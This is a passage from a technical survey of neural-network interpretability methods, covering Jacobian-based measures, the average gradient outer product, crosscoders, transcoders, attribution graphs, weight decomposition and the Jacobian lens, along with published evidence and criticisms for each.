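The new scale can reverse a comparison. After training on XOR, the average participation ratio for 3 × 3 minors was 2.99 in networks with 8 hidden units and 4.94 in those with 32. The narrow networks look more concentrated by this measure, but their maximum ratio is only 7.5, compared with 70.4 for the wide ones. On the new scale, where higher scores mean more concentration, the narrow networks scored 0.47 and the wide ones 0.64. Before training, the narrow networks scored 0.26 and the wide ones 0.12.

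Fernández and colleagues also measured the wide networks after every epoch (one pass through the training data). By epoch 19, C₂ had risen above 0.2, although the networks still predicted no better than a constant. It peaked at 0.66 around epoch 238, then fell slightly while R² on test data rose from about 0.85 to 0.93. Concentration came before good predictions, but that order alone doesn't show that concentration helped the networks predict.

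Dead units, whose input weights are negligible, may explain part of the peak. An average of 13 of the 32 units were dead around the maximum, and only about 5 were at the end. Dead units differ from the units described in the proof, which switch on and off with the input. But dead units can't account for the early rise, because C₂ had already passed 0.5 by epoch 52 and none appeared before epoch 65.

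### Handwritten digits

Vanherreweghe, Freedman and Adams (2025), in *Scale-Agnostic Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Neural Networks*, extended the search to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Their networks had two hidden layers of 64, 128 or 256 units. The widest first layer has about 220 trillion 3 × 3 minors, so they sampled up to 10,000 combinations of units and 10,000 of pixels. (They define the participation ratio the other way up, as L2 over L1, so higher values mean more concentration.)

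Minors were more concentrated in trained networks than in untrained ones, and more so in wider networks. The effect was stronger for pairs of units than for single entries, and stronger in the first hidden layer than in the second. Trained networks of all three widths classified about 98% of test digits correctly, even though their minors differed in concentration.

The paper's title refers to a test of spatial scale, in which Vanherreweghe and colleagues computed minors from pixels within 7 to 28 pixels of a random point, and then from pixels at least 14 apart. The concentration remained higher than in untrained networks in every case. In the first layer, some of this consistency follows from the formula for J, in which a unit's slope multiplies its entire row. Switching a unit off therefore removes its response to nearby and distant pixels alike.

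Training on randomly shifted digits lowered the concentration ratio by about 30%. Vanherreweghe and colleagues suggest that more varied data reduces the need for extreme geometry, but they did not test this explanation. The theorem also applies less directly here, since it would require at least 1,569 hidden units for 784 inputs.

None of these experiments shows whether the geometry helps a network learn. Freedman and Mulligan mention that penalizing the pattern during training can prevent learning, but they give no results, and a penalty could interfere with learning in other ways. Vanherreweghe and colleagues propose better tests, such as encouraging the pattern in advance and checking whether the network learns faster. Tests on large models would also need reliable ways to estimate concentration from a tiny sample of minors.

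### How separate two inputs stay

If the question is whether a layer keeps two inputs apart, we can compare the columns of J instead of its minors. The matrix g = JᵀJ contains their inner products. For inputs x and y, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, define

factorisation = 1 − |g_xy|/(g_xx + g_yy)

The score is 1 when changing x and changing y move the activation vector in perpendicular directions. The first layer in the minors table scores 1. The second has g_xx = g_yy = 2 and g_xy = 1, so it scores 0.75. Rotating the hidden space doesn't change g, so this measure, unlike the participation ratio, doesn't depend on the neuron axes.

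The score can't fall below 0.5, because |g_xy| is never more than half of g_xx + g_yy. It can also be high when both inputs move the activation along the same line. For example, if the columns are (10, 0) and (1, 0), the score is 0.90 because one column is much longer than the other. The cosine between the columns, which is 1 here, can be used to detect this. With more than two inputs, there is no single standard score, so one has to examine the off-diagonal entries of g.

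Liang and colleagues trained networks to draw a blurred dot at given x and y coordinates, each represented by its own set of input units. The training data left out dots in a central region of the picture but included every individual x and y value. When asked for a dot in the missing region, the networks drew several dots, roughly a blend of training pictures. Here, J is the derivative of each layer's activations with respect to x and y. The factorisation score computed from J fell with depth in both convolutional and fully connected networks.

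When the training data also included pictures of single horizontal and vertical stripes, networks learned to place dots in a region missing from the dot data. This shows that training can solve the problem, but it doesn't show that the low factorisation score caused the problem, because the stripes also changed much else in the network. A layer with a low score can still hold both coordinates, because a linear readout can separate two overlapping directions, as with French and dog.

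### The average gradient outer product

The measures so far describe the hidden layer without asking which of its responses affect the output. For a network with a single output f, the gradient ∇f lists how much f changes with each input. The *average gradient outer product* (AGOP) is

G = average of (∇f)(∇f)ᵀ over the data

For any unit vector u, uᵀGu is the average squared rate at which the output changes along u. The leading eigenvectors of G are therefore the input directions that affect the output most. Averaging over the data makes G less local than a single Jacobian, but G does not show which inputs each direction matters for.

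Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues proposed the *neural feature ansatz* in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) and included it in work they published in *Science* in 2024. It states that training makes WᵀW proportional to G, where W is a layer's weight matrix and the gradients in G are taken with respect to that layer's inputs. The layer would then amplify the input directions that most influence the output.

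In networks trained on 121 classification tasks with tabular data, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. For four tasks with photographs of faces, it was 0.97 or higher in the first layer. (The first-layer weights in the tabular tests started near zero, which reduces the traces of random initialization.)

The matrix G can also show which inputs a network relies on. One network detected lipstick with 90.8% accuracy, but G highlighted the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points, while replacing the eyes in the same way lowered it by 27.2 points. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the inputs themselves and measured the effect.

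The ansatz is not a general law. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved a version of it for networks without nonlinearities. If L linear layers start from suitably balanced weights, WᵀW for the first layer equals G to the power 1/L throughout training (in the idealized limit of very small steps). For nonlinear networks, they give a counterexample:

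f = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂)

Two hidden units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) compute this exactly, so WᵀW is the identity matrix. If positive and negative inputs are equally common and independent, each entry of the gradient equals 1 with probability 1/2, and both equal 1 with probability 1/4. G therefore has rows (1/2, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/2), and no power of it is proportional to the identity. Adding a third unit with weights (1, 1) and an output weight of zero makes WᵀW exactly proportional to G, although the new unit doesn't affect the output.

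*Emergence in non-neural models* (2024), which uses G to the power 1/2, notes that the ansatz typically gives a close but imperfect match, and that its accuracy depends on the initialization, architecture, data and training procedure. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) reports a larger mismatch under an alternative training rule called polar updates. Between 83% and 90% of G lay in the directions relevant to the task, but only 29% to 50% of the squared weights did. The two shares would be equal under the simplest form of the ansatz. The paper did not test versions that use a power of G.

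Two other papers study the conditions that produce the match. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) use the conditions that hold when training has converged to derive a different formula. It fits the learned features better than the original ansatz and explains why the ansatz works in most settings. *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies when the two matrices share eigenvectors, using linear networks as the exact reference case.

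A close match would still leave the hidden layer partly undetermined. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) points out that different hidden layers can compute the same function and therefore have the same G. For example, both of these networks output x₁:

ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁)

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂)

The gradient is (1, 0) in both cases, so G correctly shows that the output does not depend on x₂. But all four hidden units in the second network respond to x₂, and their Jacobian would show this.

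## How features persist, change and merge across layers

A Jacobian taken at one hidden layer covers only that layer, but most features in a transformer pass through many layers. They travel in the residual stream. If layer 3 adds 2w to this running sum, the sum at layer 20 still contains 2w unless some module in between has added a negative amount of w. Keeping a feature therefore takes no further computation. (It does get fainter. Modules rescale the stream by its overall length before reading it, so if later additions double the length, a reading along w falls by half.)

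Suppose a feature with value f has the direction (1, 0, 0). The next MLP can do three things to it:

- *Keep it*. The MLP writes nothing that depends on f, and the direction stays the same.
- *Shift it*. The MLP reads f and writes 0.75f along (0, 1, 0). The stream now contains f times (1, 0.75, 0), so the feature's direction has turned by 37 degrees. If the MLP also writes −f along (1, 0, 0), only the new direction is left.
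- *Merge it*. The MLP reads f together with another feature g and writes ReLU(f + g − 1) along (0, 0, 1). This is a new feature, and the old ones can stay where they are.

In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Chris Olah found an early example of merging when it traced how the image classifier InceptionV1 detects cars. One neuron responded to cars, and its strongest inputs from the layer below included detectors for windows and wheels. Windows raised the neuron's activation near the top of its field of view and lowered it near the bottom, and wheels did the reverse. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so each layer has to pass on whatever later layers need. The layer after the car neuron spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detected dogs.

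### Crosscoders

An SAE trained on one layer uses only that layer's activations, so separate SAEs learn a persistent feature again at every layer. Suppose features 1 and 2 are present in five consecutive layers and combine to form feature 3, which is present in the last three. Five SAEs would need 13 latents to represent these three features, and most of the links between latents would connect copies of the same feature.

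Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed learning one set of latents for all the layers together. With hₗ for the activation at layer l, a *crosscoder* computes

z = ReLU(E₁h₁ + E₂h₂ + … + b)

ĥₗ = Dₗz + cₗ

Each latent has one value per token but a separate direction in each layer, given by its column of Dₗ. Training penalizes the latent's value multiplied by the sum of its directions' lengths, which pushes a direction towards zero in layers where the feature is absent. The lengths therefore show which layers contain the feature, and comparing the angles between layers shows whether its direction changes.

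In an 18-layer language model, most latents were strongest at one layer and weakened before and after it. Some disappeared abruptly, but many faded slowly and kept a substantial length in most layers. Their directions were far more stable from layer to layer than expected by chance, but still drifted considerably, even across layers where the feature remained strong. The residual connection alone would have preserved these directions exactly, so the layers must be changing them.

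Lindsey and colleagues trained latents that read the residual stream just before an MLP and reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. The latents fell into three clear groups: those present only before the MLP, those present only in its output, and those present in both. For latents in both, the direction before the MLP was on average only weakly similar to the direction in its output. The MLP apparently reads many features and writes them back along different directions. The latents found only in the output were newly computed and often more abstract than their inputs. One responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and each of its strongest inputs responded to one such word in particular contexts.

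These are preliminary results, and part of the drift could come from the method. A crosscoder treats whatever is active on the same inputs as one feature. If a later layer computed a different property that happened to occur in the same texts, the crosscoder could show it as the old feature with a new direction. When a feature grows slowly over several layers, those layers may build it jointly, or one may build it and the next ones amplify it.

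### Features that move during training

The layer where a feature is easiest to detect can also change during training. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) call this *migration* in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*. They trained a small 12-layer vision transformer for 300 epochs on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At many points in training, they fitted an SAE with 960 latents to each layer, using only the vector of the special token that the transformer uses to classify the image.

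To find a latent at another layer or epoch, the researchers ranked the test images by how strongly they activated it and compared that ranking with rankings from the new location. They used the better of two scores, one from the best-matching latent of the SAE trained at the new location and one from applying the original SAE to the new activations. After discarding weak matches, they calculated each feature's average layer at the start and end of its active period. They counted a feature as migrating if that average moved by more than one layer and the feature wasn't spread widely over the layers.

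Järve and colleagues grouped features by the epoch and layer where they first detected them, and found that features rarely moved to deeper layers, with no more than 4% doing so in any group. Features moved to earlier layers more often, mostly in the first part of training, and the average shift reached about 2.5 layers in the most affected groups. Features in deep layers settled sooner than those in shallow ones. The overall direction of movement was the same on a second dataset with ten broad classes, but the later layers were most affected there, whereas the early layers were most affected on ImageNet. The experiment used one kind of network and did not repeat runs. SAE latents also vary with the random seed, so some of the apparent movement may come from failed matches.

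When a feature's direction changes during training, the layers that read it have to change too. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) use this to explain why a network trained on a second task often forgets the first. If the direction turns by 60 degrees and the readout doesn't change, the value it reads falls by half. Adjusting the readout fixes this as long as the feature still has a dimension to itself. If the direction has turned towards those of other features, or has shrunk while overlapping with them, the feature has less capacity, and later layers can't restore it. In their simplified linear model, the vectors of features that the second task never activates stay the same unless weight decay shrinks them. The worst damage occurs when both tasks use a feature but need it to push the answer in opposite directions.

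Crosscoders can compare stages of training as well as layers. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) applied one to the middle layer of the language model Pythia-1B after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. It estimated how much each latent helped the model make verbs agree with their subjects at each stage. Latents for word endings such as "-ists" mattered most at the first two stages, while one for plural nouns that refer to people became important only at the second stage. A latent for the word piece "man" had 52% of its total effect at the first stage, 1% at the second and 46% at the third, so a feature can lose nearly all its influence on a task and later regain it.

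### Transcoders

To trace how features merge, we need to know how much each one contributes to the next. SAE latents make this difficult. The MLP's neurons lie between a latent before the MLP and a latent after it, and the slopes of those neurons change with the input. A *transcoder* is a sparse model that takes an MLP's input h and learns to predict the MLP's output, replacing the neurons with latents:

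z = ReLU(Uh + b)

MLP(h) ≈ Dz + c

Take latent i in one layer and latent j in a later one. The first adds zᵢDᵢ to the residual stream, where Dᵢ is its column of D. The second reads the stream along uⱼ, its row of U. Since the stream is a sum, the direct contribution of i to the weighted sum entering j is

uⱼ·(zᵢDᵢ) = zᵢ·(uⱼ·Dᵢ)

The activation zᵢ depends on the input, but the product uⱼ·Dᵢ depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. If a "Copenhagen" latent has an activation of 3 and its product with a "Denmark" latent is 0.4, it contributes 1.2 to the "Denmark" latent. On a text where its activation is 6, it contributes 2.4.

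Shi and colleagues point out that this guarantees little. The fixed product is a property of the transcoders, so it describes the network only as far as they imitate its MLPs. A contribution of 1.2 also doesn't show that the second latent becomes active, because its total input may stay below the threshold. Findings on how well transcoders imitate MLPs conflict. Dunefsky and colleagues (2024) found that transcoders matched or beat SAEs in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, but the Gemma Scope researchers found them strictly worse in six layers of Gemma 2 2B.

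### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

Transcoders trained layer by layer still duplicate persistent features. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found a path of length seven that consisted entirely of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. They therefore trained *cross-layer transcoders*, whose latents read the stream at one layer and help to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. With 10 million latents for an 18-layer model, they could replace all the MLPs and still get the same most likely next token on half of their test prompts. (These were prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.)

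To make the replacement exact for a single prompt, they freeze the attention weights and rescaling factors at their original values and add *error nodes*, which supply whatever the latents do not reproduce. The contributions between tokens, active latents, error nodes and possible outputs then form an *attribution graph*.

The model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph for this prompt, latents for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate latents that promote the letters D, A and G in the right positions, which in turn activate latents for "DAG" as a whole. When the researchers reversed the sign of either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" latents in the original model, the latents that promote "DA" became weaker, as the graph predicts.

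Some features can't be merged in one step. Suppose a latent takes separate features for two numbers a and b as input and should be active only when a + b = 5. Its weighted input has the form p(a) + q(b) + c, so the values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as the values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two values are positive, at least one of the others must be too, and the latent is also active for a sum of 4 or 6. The network therefore needs an intermediate feature. For 36 + 59, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku contains latents for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9", which feed latents for "the sum ends in 5". A separate path estimates the rough size of the sum. Reversing the "ends in 6" latents changed only the last digit of the model's answer, from 95 to 98.

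Ameisen and colleagues compared the two kinds of transcoder on the 18-layer model, each with 10 million latents in total:

| | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length from token to output | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Completeness score | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Replacement score | 0.37 | 0.61 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from latents and tokens rather than error nodes. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only paths to the output that start at the prompt, not at an error node. By this measure, cross-layer transcoders leave 39% of the influence on the output unexplained, and per-layer transcoders leave 63%.

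Most of the improvement seems to come from the shorter paths, since the two kinds of transcoder are almost equally good at a single step. If 78% of the influence survives each step, about 40% is left after 3.7 steps, while 80% per step leaves about 60% after 2.3 steps. These rough figures are close to the measured scores.

Shorter paths are an advantage only if they match the steps the network actually takes. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and the two kinds then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this exchange. The training objective can favour leaving out a step because it penalizes a latent according to its activation and the length of all its output vectors joined into one. Two outputs of length 1 from the same latent have a joint length of 1.41, while two latents with one such output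 each have a total length of 2. A Copenhagen latent that writes both "Denmark" and whatever a later layer computes from "Denmark" can therefore incur a smaller penalty than a pair of latents that follow the actual order.

Interventions on the original model partly support the graphs. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent. When the researchers made the same change in both the replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew quickly over the following layers.

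Freezing the attention weights also hides some of the computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. The reason is presumably that "Aunt" came before it.

### Interference weights

An attribution graph describes one prompt. One way to describe the whole network is to drop the activations and list the fixed products uⱼ·Dᵢ for all pairs of latents, but many of these products don't correspond to anything the network learned.

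Suppose training has linked feature A to feature B, so that B reads the stream along A's direction, (1, 0). An unrelated feature C has the direction (0.3, 0.95). Its inner product with B's readout is 0.3, so C appears linked to B with a weight of 0.3, although training never linked them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these false links *interference weights*. They exist in the network, since C adds 0.3 to B's weighted sum whenever C has value 1. But they don't help the network, and they may never affect its output if B's threshold is above 0.3 or C never occurs when B is close to its threshold.

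Ignoring small weights doesn't solve the problem. If a fourth feature has a learned link to B with a weight of 0.2, any cutoff that removes C's false link removes this real one as well.

Olah and colleagues show the effect in small networks. In the toy model of superposition, one can treat each entry of WᵀW as a link from an input feature to an output feature. The task needs only the links from each feature to itself. With 100 features and 20 dimensions, two networks trained from different random starts both gave these links clearly positive weights, but the interference weights, which are the weights on the other links, were unrelated between the two networks.

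That network was too easy a test because its real links were also its largest. The researchers then trained networks that passed 128 features through 16 dimensions, on a task in which each output combines several inputs with weights between 0 and 1. In these networks, real and false links overlapped in size. The same overlap seems to occur in a one-layer language model for a feature that detects base64 text. Olah and colleagues describe their note as informal and ask readers to have low confidence in it, but the overlap follows from the geometry whenever some learned links are weak.

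A more principled test is to remove a link and see whether the loss rises. Ten million latents form about 50 trillion pairs, however, so nobody can test them all. Ameisen and colleagues use a cheaper score that takes into account how often two latents are active together:

(uⱼ·Dᵢ) · E[zᵢzⱼ] / E[zⱼ]

where E is the average over many texts. If B and C are never active together, the false link of 0.3 scores zero. For a latent that promotes the names of games, this ranking removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as one to ultimate frisbee. But the score has a blind spot. If C had a learned link of −2 whose effect was to keep B switched off, B and C would again never be active together, and this important link would also score zero.

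### Decomposing the weights

Another approach is to start from the network's own weights and split them into parts according to when they matter. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed the method furthest, building on the earlier *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces plus a small remainder:

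W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece of the matrix reads its input along one direction v and writes along one direction u. The matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the pieces can read overlapping features.

Another network estimates the importance g of each piece for each token, from 0 to 1. Training multiplies each piece by a factor between g and 1 and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same. A piece with importance 1 therefore always stays intact, while one with importance 0 can be kept, weakened or removed. Some factors are random, and an adversary chooses others to do as much damage as possible. Further penalties keep the importances low and favor pieces that matter on few inputs.

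The requirement covers every combination of unimportant pieces because removing them all at once can hide their individual effects. If one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one changes the output by 5, so both must count as important. The method can also deal with interference. On a text with C but not A, the piece that links A to B still produces a reading of 0.3, but its importance can be 0 if the output doesn't depend on it.

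Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 pieces, of which about 205 matter for a typical token. When they repeated the decomposition with half to four times as many pieces available, the number that were ever active stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of active transcoder latents grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. This is good evidence that the method avoids the splitting seen in sparse dictionaries, though it doesn't show that the pieces are the right ones.

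The pieces can also span several attention heads, so they can capture computations that attribution graphs leave out. In one layer, a query piece and a key piece together accounted for much of the attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced that attention.

The decomposition reproduces the model only approximately. With random factors, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after 27% of its training computation. The adversary does far more damage, and the damage grows with the number of steps it takes to search for harmful factors:

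| Search steps | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore still matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks would not necessarily be desirable, but the failures after longer searches mean the importances can't simply be trusted.

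Olah and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the weights individual features need may not sum to the network's actual weight. For example, if the next layer has to double both features in the antipodal pair h = f₁ − f₂, a single weight of 2 is enough. Each feature needs the full weight of 2, but splitting the weight into one part per feature would divide the 2 between them. Shi and colleagues add that nobody has tested whether weight decomposition can separate learned links from interference in a network where both are known.

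## Jacobian measures between layers and at the output

Transcoders and weight decomposition use weights to describe how features are linked. Derivatives measure these links as the network runs. The Jacobians discussed earlier related hidden units to a network's raw inputs. In language models, it is more useful to relate the features before an MLP to those after it, a middle layer to the output, or one layer to the next.

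### Jacobian SAEs

Suppose we train one SAE on the vectors entering an MLP and another on the vectors leaving it. Each side then has a short list of active latents, but every output latent on the list may still depend a little on every input latent. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train the two SAEs together with a penalty on these dependencies:

L = input reconstruction error + output reconstruction error + (λ/k²)·Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

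Jᵢⱼ is the derivative of output latent i with respect to input latent j. A change in input latent j affects output latent i through the first SAE's dictionary, the MLP and the second SAE's encoder.

With 32,000 latents on each side, J has about a billion entries for every token. Both SAEs use TopK, however, so at most k latents on each side are active. A small change to an inactive input latent doesn't lift it into the top k, so it never reaches the MLP, and an inactive output latent stays at zero. Only the k² entries that link active latents can be nonzero, which is 1,024 entries for k = 32. The chain rule gives them directly:

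J = E·V·S·U·D

D contains the k active columns of the input dictionary, U and V are the MLP's weight matrices, S is a diagonal matrix of the neurons' slopes, and E contains the k active rows of the output encoder. Training such a pair on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for a single ordinary SAE, so the penalty added little to the time needed to train two SAEs.

In Pythia-410M with λ = 0.5, far fewer entries of J exceeded 0.01 than with two ordinary SAEs. The model's loss with reconstructed activations was only slightly worse, and the latents were about as interpretable. Larger values of λ eventually damaged the reconstructions, almost entirely on the output side, which Farnik and colleagues can't yet explain. (Counting entries above a fixed threshold slightly flatters the method, because the penalty also shrinks entries, and the count would fall even if they all shrank together.)

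The comparison with randomly initialised models is better evidence. J was sparser in the trained model than in the same model with random weights, with both ordinary and Jacobian SAEs, and adding the penalty increased sparsity much more in the trained model.

A derivative describes only the effect of small changes, so Farnik and colleagues also tested larger ones by subtracting 1 from input latents whose typical value was 2.5. For 97.7% of the pairs they sampled, the output latent changed by almost exactly the amount the derivative predicted. A near-zero Jacobian entry is therefore good evidence that one latent has little effect on another for that token. The MLP can still do more than add features. For example, an output equal to f₁·f₂ is linear in f₁ while f₂ stays fixed, but its derivative with respect to f₁ is f₂, so the strength of the link varies from token to token. The method also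 handles only one MLP at a time and leaves out attention.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

A language model scores each token by the inner product of the rescaled final activation with the token's row of the *unembedding matrix* W_U. The *logit lens* applies the same step to an activation h from a middle layer:

softmax(W_U·norm(h))

where norm is the model's final rescaling step. This amounts to skipping all the later layers, and it goes wrong if they change a feature's direction. Suppose "spider" has the direction (1, 0) in a middle layer, while W_U reads the word "spider" along (0, 1). A layer in between moves the feature by subtracting h₁ from the first coordinate and adding it to the second, so its Jacobian has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). Leaving out the rescaling, the logit lens gives the activation (1, 0) a score of 0 for "spider". Multiplying by the Jacobian first turns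 (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the score becomes 1.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, make this correction with one matrix per layer. Their *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, is

J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t)

lens(h) = softmax(W_U·norm(J·h))

The average covers 1,000 prompts of ordinary text, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. It includes later positions because attention can carry a feature forward to later words. If J is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the published code sums over the later positions instead of averaging, and skips the first 16 positions of each prompt because their activations are atypical.

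A token's *J-lens vector* is its row of W_U·J. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that this vector is the direction in which a small step raises the token's score fastest, on average across contexts. Averaging keeps a direction's general effect on the output and drops effects specific to one prompt.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, compares the J-lens with the logit lens on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens ranks "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24. With the logit lens, "spider" doesn't appear among the top tokens until after layer 26.

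### Why an averaged derivative can work

A network's response is nonlinear, so it isn't obvious that an average of local slopes should describe a whole activation. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show when it does. Let f be the map from a middle-layer activation to the average of the present and future final activations. If the middle-layer activations follow a normal distribution with covariance Σ, then

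average Jacobian = Cov(f(h), h)·Σ⁻¹

The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear prediction of f(h) from h. If h isn't normally distributed, this regression slope can differ from the average slope of f. For example, if f(h) = h³ in one dimension and h is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, both slopes are 3. If h is always close to −1 or 1, the average slope is still about 3, but the regression slope is about 1. Individual sparse features are far from normally distributed, although sums of many features are closer.

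In Qwen3-8B, the errors from both nonlinearity and non-normality were largest in early layers. This fits the finding of Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues that readouts from roughly the first third of a model are mostly noise.

The average also gives some features more weight than others. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians, and that using only the top 10% to 20% of positions improved the lens. According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the lens favours directions along which small changes grow from layer to layer and have similar effects across positions and contexts. A feature that matters briefly, or only in certain contexts, can be present in the activation but hardly show up in the lens.

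### J-space and the swap experiment

*J-space* is the set of sums of at most k J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights, where k is usually 25 or less. It is not defined as a subspace because a vocabulary usually has many more tokens than a layer has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors overlap and may together span the whole activation space. In terms of the additive model, the J-lens vectors would be the part of the feature dictionary that is labeled with words. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in J-space, which the researchers find approximately by adding one vector at a time. This component never accounted for more than about 10% of the variance of activations.

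To test how much this component matters, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues computed vectors for many concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each concept, they took the activation just before the answer to "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space component, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component contained a median of 6% to 7% of the vector's variance.

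The test prompts asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers replaced the vector for the model's own choice with the vector for another item that was not among its ten most likely answers:

| What they swapped | Trials in which the new item reached the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept vectors | 59% |
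| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

Holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values as well reduced the remainder's effect to zero. The small effect it had before evidently came from later layers copying the concept back into J-space.

So a small part of a concept's vector can have most of the influence on whether the model names the concept when all changes are scaled to the same size. A component with 6.5% of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the remainder, so the comparison measures how effective its direction is per unit of length. It's also not surprising that directions chosen for their effect on a word's score can make the model output that word.

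Experiments in which the swapped word is not the answer are more informative. *J-Space* reports that swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. Swapping France for China changed the answers to questions about a capital, a language and a continent. In a systematic set of 192 such trials, the answer matched the new concept in 76, and in 101 when the swap strength was doubled. Different later computations can therefore use the same direction, though not reliably.

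Another test shows that a model can store one property in more than one form. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage, then swapped Spanish for French in J-lens coordinates. The model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote good Spanish when asked to continue the passage. A probe for "is in Spanish" might find either representation.

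### Criticisms and replications

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens already finds much of the same structure. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared the two lenses on Minerva-7B by looking for words that the model represents internally but doesn't output. The J-lens did slightly better, finding them in two to four more prompts than the logit lens in every range of layers, at best 25 against 21. Intervening with the target word's direction corrected 11 answers, while using a random direction or an unrelated word corrected none, so the directions are specific.

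*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's request, argues that much of the advantage comes from including later positions. In the original paper's tests, a version restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens. Correcting for changes of direction may therefore matter less than the spider example suggests. However, Anthropic's researchers thought that even the restricted version gave better readouts in the earlier layers.

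The reviewer also considers a simpler explanation for the swaps. The vector for "France" might resemble the one for "Paris", so that changing the country changes the capital directly. If this fully explained the swaps, swapping the two capitals should work at least as well in the same layers. In Claude, swapping the countries worked much better there, which suggests that the model does represent the country as a step towards the answer. On some prompts in Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps worked about equally well. The reviewer and two colleagues reproduced several of the paper's other results on that model, using a lens fitted on only 25 prompts. The reviewer concludes that the J-lens finds something real but imperfectly approximates the representations the model uses.

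An informal replication on GPT-2 had the opposite result. On 60 new prompts, it measured how highly each lens ranks the model's final next-token prediction. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. It also did better at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which the J-lens should be good at.

Too little data probably doesn't explain this failure. Refitting the lens on 150 passages instead of 30 hardly changed the result, and *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found that a related lens for Qwen3-VL-8B gave similar overall results with 100 prompts and with 1,000. Unusual early positions explain some of the failure. Leaving out the first 32 positions improved the average rank in early layers from about 8,300 to 400, but the logit lens still did better.

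The J-lens is mainly for finding intermediate concepts such as "spider", but the next-token test gives a lens a poor score if it shows "spider" where the model is about to output "eight". The logit lens is also known to work unusually well on GPT-2, and both versions tested are tiny by current standards. Still, the test of later tokens is harder to dismiss, and the next-token result is a reason not to assume that an averaged Jacobian improves readouts in every model.

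### What each layer does to a direction

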